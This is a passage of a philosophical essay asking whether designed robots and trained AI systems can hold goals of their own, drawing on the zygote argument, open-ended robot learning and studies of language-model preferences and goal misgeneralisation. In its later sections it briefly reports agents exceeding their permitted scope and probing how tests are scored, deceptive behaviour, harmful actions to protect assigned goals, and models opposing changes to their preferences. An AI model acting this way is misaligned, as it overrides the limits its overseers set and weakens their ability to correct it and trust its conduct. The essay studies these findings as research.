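The dean overrode values Beth already had, but a new robot has none to override, so Mele's story about Ernie is a closer comparison. Ernie lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, and chooses its atoms so that it will grow into a man who brings the event about. Thirty years later Ernie, who is healthy and self-controlled, rationally judges that a certain act is best and does it, which causes the event.

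Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), quotes the argument that Mele built on this case. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
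3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise. Compatibilists, who think that free will is compatible with determinism, have to reject at least one premise. List cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

Fischer, a compatibilist, rejects the first premise by starting with an ordinary case and changing it step by step until it resembles Diana's. John and Mary use contraception, which fails, and they have a son who does the same act thirty years later for the same reasons. If anyone in a deterministic universe can be responsible, this man is, and it is irrelevant that his parents did not want a child. Fischer then changes the parents' intentions. First they want a baby, then they have detailed hopes for him, and finally they conceive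 him at a certain moment in order to make him do that act. Fischer thinks none of these changes affects the son's responsibility, and that replacing the parents with Diana would not affect it either.

Fischer does not claim to have proved that Ernie is responsible. Someone who starts with Diana's story and finds Ernie unfree can conclude that John and Mary's son is unfree too. Fischer calls this a stalemate, because the argument gives no reason to start with one story rather than the other.

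Other compatibilists accept that Ernie is unfree but reject the second premise. They think Diana's plan makes the difference because she intended this very act and made sure it would happen, which ordinary parents do not do.

In the robot case, Vera plays Diana's role. If Fischer is right that a creator's intentions are irrelevant, Vera's robot owns its devotion to roses as much as Tom's does. If an effective plan makes a difference, Tom's robot may own its devotion while Vera's does not. If determinism rules out freedom, then in a deterministic universe neither robot is free, and neither is any person. So on all three views, Tom's robot is no worse off than a person just because somebody chose its learning rule.

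This helps the case for developmental robots, which are usually more like Tom's than Vera's, because their designers cannot predict in detail what the robots will come to want. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that design generally excuses a machine from responsibility because it resembles covert manipulation, but he makes an exception for design weak and abstract enough to leave the machine sufficient freedom. He is not sure anyone can say where the threshold lies. An instruction to sort the fruit in a particular bowl would clearly be too specific, but a general preference for learning might be abstract enough.

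*The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015) notes that, after a discussion in 2012, Mele stopped concluding that determinism *prevents* free will and drew a weaker conclusion that leaves open what prevents it. Similarly, even if every robot so far has lacked goals of its own, design may not be the reason. The star robot, for example, could not lose its interest or reconsider it, and either inability would be a defect even in a robot that nobody had designed.

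### Keeping an open-ended robot useful

Some engineers would worry about a robot with goals entirely its own. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) want robots that keep learning without set tasks but still do what people need. They warn that a curious robot may become fixated on anything that surprises it. It might look through somebody's bag, break fragile things while practising with them, or enter a room where it isn't allowed.

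They describe a way of measuring how well such a robot learns. First it explores on its own. Then it has to carry out tasks drawn at random from all those a user might set in that environment, and its average performance shows how much it has learned. This works in a laboratory with a few objects. In a real house there is so much to learn that a robot may spend its free time on skills nobody will ever ask for. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore propose to direct its exploration through a hierarchy with three levels:

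| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What a designer or user wants from the robot | A user wants her fruit sorted into different containers |
| Desire | The robot's own representation of the purpose, which applies in any setting | Each kind of fruit in its own container |
| Goal | A particular state that satisfies the desire in a particular setting | Bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case |

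In another kitchen, the same desire might lead to a different goal, such as apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The designer does not have to know what is in either kitchen, because the robot finds out for itself which arrangements satisfy the desire.

Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish two kinds of desire. Designers build in a *need*, such as keeping the battery charged or collecting pictures of fruit to learn from. The robot learns a *mission*, usually from a user. Sorting fruit would be a mission if the robot had worked out from the user's behaviour or instructions that she wanted it done. The designers must still build in something that makes the robot pay attention to what she wants.

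Errors can occur between any two levels. The robot might wrongly conclude that the user wants her fruit sorted by colour and put green apples with green pears, in which case its desire does not match her purpose. Or it might have the right desire but find no suitable goal because it fails to recognise a fruit bowl in a new kitchen as a container.

The robot also has to choose between desires. In an earlier version of this approach, Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, gave each need a drive that depends on how far the robot is from satisfying it:

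*D*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*x*ₜ − *n*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₜ is the robot's current internal state, and *n*ⱼ is the state that would satisfy need *j*. By choosing a different function *f*ⱼ for each need, the designer decides which needs take priority.

Suppose the drive to sort fruit equals the share of the fruit still unsorted, the drive to recharge equals the square of the share of the battery that is empty, and the robot acts on whichever drive is larger. With 30 per cent of the fruit unsorted and the battery 40 per cent empty, the drives are 0.30 and 0.16, so the robot sorts fruit. With the same amount of fruit unsorted, it would switch to looking for a socket once the battery was about 55 per cent empty. If the designer had not squared the battery share, the robot would switch at 30 per cent. The designer thus controls the robot's priorities without knowing where the sockets are.

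A robot of this kind can acquire goals, since nobody specified in advance that it should put pears on a plate. However, that goal is a *new subgoal*, which the robot would drop if it served no desire. A mission is a better candidate for a *new final goal*, because the robot learns it after leaving its designers. But Baldassarre and colleagues want a mission to stay as close as possible to the user's purpose. They would presumably regard it as a fault if the robot came to prefer arranging fruit in patterns.

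A goal that serves somebody's purpose may still belong to the robot. A nurse serves the purposes of a hospital and may care about her patients more than its managers do. The robot's case differs if its makers can replace its desires whenever they like. Hakli and Mäkelä note that the members of a group, such as a company, always keep control of it, whereas a robot can at some point act without continuous human control. The sleeper's robot has reached that point, because she cannot correct it before 2401. If Vera can change her robot's preferences overnight, looking after the roses remains her project in a stronger sense, because the robot keeps doing it only as long as she allows.

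Continuing control is therefore a better reason than design for saying that a robot's goals belong to its makers. Installing a robot's first desire doesn't override any earlier ones, but if Vera replaces desires that her robot has developed and endorsed over several years, she does to it roughly what the dean did to Beth.

### What depends on the answer

Steve Petersen, a philosopher, has defended building robots that want to do our chores, even if the robots are persons. Unlike a slave, who has to work against her will, a robot designed to love doing laundry gets what it wants when it does the laundry. Petersen does not think that being designed makes the desire worthless, since people do not choose their basic desires either. If a designed goal can still be the robot's own, this is a serious defence, because the robot is happily pursuing its own goal.

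Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to such designs for machines that deserve as much moral consideration as people. They especially worry that people will build machines that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers' benefit. One of their examples is a conscious probe that delights in the prospect of destroying itself in the sun for research. They propose that designers give such machines self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those they started with.

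Petersen and his critics can agree that the laundry robot endorses its work, but they disagree, as Frankfurt and Mele do, about whether endorsement is enough. Schwitzgebel and Garza's proposal would let a robot do something like what the mercenary did. The robot's contentment is better evidence that the arrangement is fair if it has a real opportunity to take up other work and still chooses laundry. If its designers made it unable to consider anything else, its contentment is weak evidence, because it would have been content with any work they had chosen.

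Freedom of this kind partly conflicts with the aims of Baldassarre and colleagues. They mention purposes such as not hurting people, and a robot that could give up any of its desires could give up that one. Designers could leave a robot free to stop wanting to do laundry but not to lose its concern for others. This seems a reasonable compromise, similar to how parents let a child choose her career but try to make sure she is never tempted to hurt anyone.

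Whether the robot has moral standing is a further question. Many philosophers think only beings that can feel have moral standing. On that view, the origin of a robot's goals matters little, because its pain would be just as bad if designers had given it the capacity for pain. Others think agency might be enough. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat consciousness and robust agency as two possible routes to moral standing, and take both seriously because nobody knows which theory is right. The argument from design matters more on the second route. If that route required goals of one's own and the argument were sound, no designed machine could gain moral standing through agency, however well it planned or reflected.

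Responsibility raises a more immediate problem. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Lavazza (2018) reports in *Human Beings and Robots* that the proposal caused protests, and finds the Parliament's criteria for a smart robot unsatisfactory. The criteria include sensors, adaptation and, optionally, learning, but not whether the robot has purposes of its own. Lavazza argues that a particular kind of purposiveness distinguishes people from smart robots, at least for now.

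Even a robot with its own purposes might not be responsible for what it did. List holds that free will requires an agent to have alternatives and control its actions, but that moral responsibility also requires the ability to think in moral terms. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will without moral responsibility. A robot could likewise be devoted to roses and choose freely how to look after them without understanding why it should not hurt a child who picks one.

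Even if a robot were responsible for its actions, its makers would still be responsible for theirs. If a father brings up his son to steal, we can blame the son for the thefts and the father for how he raised him. If Vera's robot injures someone while protecting her roses, she has to answer for planning its devotion to them, whether or not the robot is also to blame. Tom didn't plan what his robot would want, but he has to answer for putting it in a house when he had no idea what that would be.

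## What today's trained AI systems show

Tom did not know what his robot would come to want, and the companies that train today's AI systems are partly in his position. They choose what a system learns from but cannot predict in detail what it will learn. The best-known systems are large language models, neural networks that use billions of adjustable numbers to produce text. Agents built on them can also search the web, write programs and control equipment.

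### Where a language model's aims come from

A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In an example from *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024), a model might learn that "A cat is" continues with "an animal" 90 per cent of the time and with "cute" 10 per cent. Predicting well often depends on what the people in the text want. A tenant's letter continues one way if she wants her boiler repaired and another if she wants her deposit back. So a model can learn a great deal about goals in pretraining without acquiring any of those goals itself.

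Engineers then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further for a shorter time. They can train it on sample answers or use reinforcement learning. In one form of reinforcement learning, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for completing longer tasks, such as repairing a program. After training, companies and users give the model instructions.

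| Source of aims | What shapes the model's behaviour | Who chooses it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, mostly by other people | Engineers | Until later training changes it |
| Sample answers | Examples to imitate | Engineers and the people they hire | Until later training changes it |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own answers and actions | Engineers, and the people or programs that do the scoring | Until later training changes it |
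| Instructions | Text that the model receives before it answers | Companies and users | One conversation, unless a program saves the text |

The order resembles the fixed schedule of stages that engineers set for some robots. Pretraining comes first because people can't usefully compare a model's answers until it can write sentences. But the model has much less influence over what it learns from than the robots had. When the AIBO bit a toy, it produced the experience it would learn from next, whereas in pretraining the model's predictions don't change the text that follows. Reinforcement learning is closer to the robots' situation because the model learns from the results of its own answers, although engineers usually choose the tasks.

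After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed. If a user and a model plan a project on Monday, the model retains nothing of the plan on Tuesday unless a program has saved notes to a file. An agent's lasting goals therefore come from its training or its files, and only the files record what happened to that particular agent.

### Goals that the reward did not settle

Training can produce an aim that nobody intended even when the reward is correct. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The program keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one, they trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials it went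 to the gem 89 per cent of the time, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to get there.

The training reward had fitted "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" equally well. The designers did not choose between them, and the program mostly followed colour. As with the star robot, the designers influenced the new interest without specifying it.

Researchers can also change the goal a program learns by changing its training. Langosco and colleagues trained programs on CoinRun, the game in which a program ran past the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made this mistake much rarer. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, describes a different way to train a program to seek the coin. The program continued to learn in levels where the coin was not at the end, but received no information about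 reward there.

It can be hard to say what the goal of such a program is. The CoinRun program has two networks, an actor that chooses movements and a critic that estimates future reward and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues let the program pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it in all 114 trials. The program's goal could therefore be described as being at the wall, based on the critic's estimates, or as going right, based on the actor's movements.

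Another of their games gives a possible example of a *new final goal*. The program had to collect keys to open chests, and it received a reward only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the program still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were worthless and the detour delayed its reward.

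The program had collected keys to open chests, and it kept collecting them when they no longer served that purpose. But it had stopped learning before the test, so, like the cautious tea robot, it could not learn that this had changed.

A program that kept learning gave up an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) rewarded the program for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. As it got better at chopping, it cut down almost all the trees and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there were few of them and to chop mainly when there were seven or more. Chopping as fast as possible was therefore not a final goal, since the program stopped doing this once it had learned that it brought little reward.

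Shah and colleagues found a similar mistake in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asked for both values before answering. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question, although its instructions were to answer once all the values were known. This aim came from the examples in the prompt, so it would presumably disappear without them.

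In these studies, "goal" has a weak sense. Shah and colleagues count a system as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, even if it doesn't represent or desire that goal. They also built many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples don't show how often it happens in practice.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Researchers have looked for unintended aims in language models by asking the models to choose between options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which state in a pair they would prefer, then repeated the questions with the options reversed, because a model may pick whichever comes first.

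They then looked for a single scale that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

The function Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average value of 1.0, a goldfish has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The difference between the averages is 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.6. Dividing the first by the second gives 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

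Such a scale fitted the larger models better than the smaller ones. The larger models also seldom had circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a hamster and a hamster to a parrot. Random answers would make a quarter of such triples circular, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

Designers had clearly not asked for some of the preferences. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

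To some extent, the models also valued situations as means to ends. Mazeika and colleagues described situations that could lead to a good outcome with different probabilities, such as 70 per cent and 20 per cent. The larger models tended to value each situation according to its likely outcome. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so their method would not have found it in just any set of answers.

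More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text. If so, the preferences are acquired, because nobody specified them, but they reflect what people have written more than anything that happened to one model. They could still be each model's own, since children who grow up in the same town often come to like the same things.

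However, a ranking of outcomes, like a value signal, is not yet a goal, because a system must also act on the outcomes it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that models do. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time, though they were still only answering questions about preferences.

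### Whether models work for what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, devised a more demanding test. They first repeated the preference measurements on seven newer models, and the resulting scales predicted 94 per cent of held-back choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country, if the model's entry won.

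Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked highly and once for one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better without knowing about the prizes. The researchers made 8,400 of these comparisons and also tried other changes to the prompt:

| Prompt for the first piece of work | Prompt for the second | How often the first won, leaving out ties |
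|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | No such encouragement | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause benefits | No sponsor or cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Encouragement produced clearly better work in 25 of the 28, so the lack of a clear effect can't be explained by the models already performing at their limit. A harmful cause made their work worse, so they weren't simply ignoring the sponsor either.

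These are strong reasons to doubt that the measured preferences are goals, but the experiment has limits. Some of the models were small, and Mazeika and colleagues had found more coherent preferences in larger ones. Preferences might also affect what a model recommends without affecting how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

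*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences measured in isolated choices only partly predict how models balance competing aims in games, where the outcome also depends on other players. People's preferences can also fail to predict their behaviour, but the standard tests for people have a record of predicting what they do when real rewards are at stake.

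### Why an unintended subgoal is weaker evidence

Agents built on language models routinely acquire new means and new subgoals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe Coscientist, a 2023 system that runs chemistry experiments. When a user asks for a reaction, Coscientist can look up suitable conditions, write a program to calculate the quantities, and read the documentation for a heating device. Nobody has to list these steps, but they all serve the reaction the user asked for.

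Other subgoals are unwanted. In 2026, agents from several laboratories exceeded their permitted scope during tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that one group of agents had apparently acted mainly to find out how its test was scored. Fourie treats deceptive behaviour in another test that year as anecdotal evidence of *instrumental goals*, which nobody programs but which help a system reach the goals it was given.

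In earlier work, Fourie explains such goals through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which holds that some things are necessary only for achieving a certain end. For example, a robot has to stay switched on to finish fetching coffee. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) likewise concerns actions that protect a goal someone else supplied.

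An unintended subgoal is weak evidence that a system has a new final goal, because the goal it was given already explains the subgoal. To look for an unintended new final goal, researchers could remove the system's reason for pursuing the subgoal and see whether it continues. For example, if agents investigate how a test is scored, researchers could explain the scoring or cancel the test, then see whether the agents keep investigating.

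Fine-tuning also gives models something like a new standard for adopting goals. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests takes on some of its users' aims and rejects others. Designers usually intend this, but the model may learn a different standard from the one they wanted. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on how to shoplift when asked. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative whatever the question because it saw few harmful questions in training. They also acknowledge another explanation, that the people comparing answers may have rewarded ones like this because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first.

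The models' poor work for harmful causes is a better candidate for an unintended standard. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to reject. The designers presumably wanted refusals, but some models accepted the task and did it worse. A standard for which tasks to accept could have spread to how well the models do them, or the harmful text in the prompt could have disrupted their writing.

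Even an unintended final goal would not automatically be the system's own. If the dean's brainwashers had mistakenly given Beth a passion for stamps, it would have been no more authentically hers than the passion the dean ordered. We would still need to know whether the system endorses the goal and can reconsider it, and whether someone else can replace it at will. Companies can often replace the goals of today's models at will by retraining them.

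Some evidence bears on whether models endorse their own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which their preferences had reversed, and the larger models were more opposed to reversing the preferences they held most strongly. This resembles Frankfurt's example of an addict who is glad of his craving. But the result again comes from forced choices, and Mazeika and colleagues say it does not indicate that present models actively resist such changes. Ward reports that models trained to make risky decisions can describe themselves as doing so, even though the training examples never mention risk-taking. But a system can know what it tends to do without having a view about whether to continue. In 2025, Ward knew of no research that had tested whether AI systems can reflect on their goals and change them.

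### Desires, characters and additional goals

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents already have desires. They base their case on Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written description and a growing record of its experiences, and a language model uses both to plan the resident's day. One resident's description included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited others, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions.

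On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The host seems to qualify. It also qualifies on Dennett's view, because its conversations would be hard to explain without supposing that it wanted the party to happen. On some other theories, desiring something involves a disposition to take pleasure in it, which would rule the host out if it cannot feel anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it, and that most theories of desire don't require consciousness.

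If they are right, the host has a desire, but the party is still a designed goal because the researchers wrote it into the description. The guests, however, began the day with no plans for a party. When invited, some changed their plans and others declined. A guest's plan to attend was therefore acquired, though it was probably a new subgoal that would lapse if the host cancelled.

A resident can also acquire an interest from its own behaviour. From time to time, the program prompts the language model to draw general conclusions from a resident's record. If the resident has often done things connected with music, the conclusion might be "I like music". This is added to the record and makes further musical activities more likely. One resident, Eddy, had this interest from the start, since his original description says he loves exploring musical styles. An interest in music would be better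 evidence of an acquired goal if it arose in a resident whose description never mentioned music.

A rival view is that language models only play characters. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds defended a version of it in 2023, using the game of Twenty Questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object at the start, but a language model need not settle on one. If a user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. In the same way, a model may write what a character with a certain goal would say without being committed to that goal. Park and colleagues themselves compared Smallville's residents to animated Disney characters and did not claim that the residents were genuine agents.

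The comparison with an actor works less well once the agent does things in the real world. An actor playing Macbeth does not want the throne and is on stage for reasons of her own, whereas a language agent may have no aims besides its character's. If it books a room and sends real invitations, the character's desire for a party explains its behavior better than anything else we know about it. Still, the same model would pursue different aims if someone gave it a different description, so it would be misleading to say that the model itself wants a party.

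According to Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, every autonomous system pursues goals it was given, but an agent can also develop additional ones. Their example is a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone and then tries to crack other things. An agent's actions and goals must also depend on its history, on abilities that can grow, and on its surroundings. Coscientist did not qualify as an agent because it had a fixed set of tools and kept nothing from one experiment to the next. Smallville's residents qualified, but only inside their simulation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but thought that a system combining the designs of Coscientist and Smallville might be.

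The obstacles they identified are practical, and engineers have already overcome some of them. For example, the agents on the simulated island kept their own notes and learned new skills. But an additional goal can be just a subgoal. The monkey may crack new objects only because they might contain food. A system could therefore be an agent by this standard without acquiring a new final goal.

If anything wants the party, it is the whole arrangement of model, files and program, which is also where Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini locate the desire. If a company replaced the language model behind the party's host overnight but kept the host's description and record, the host would probably carry on with the invitations the next morning.
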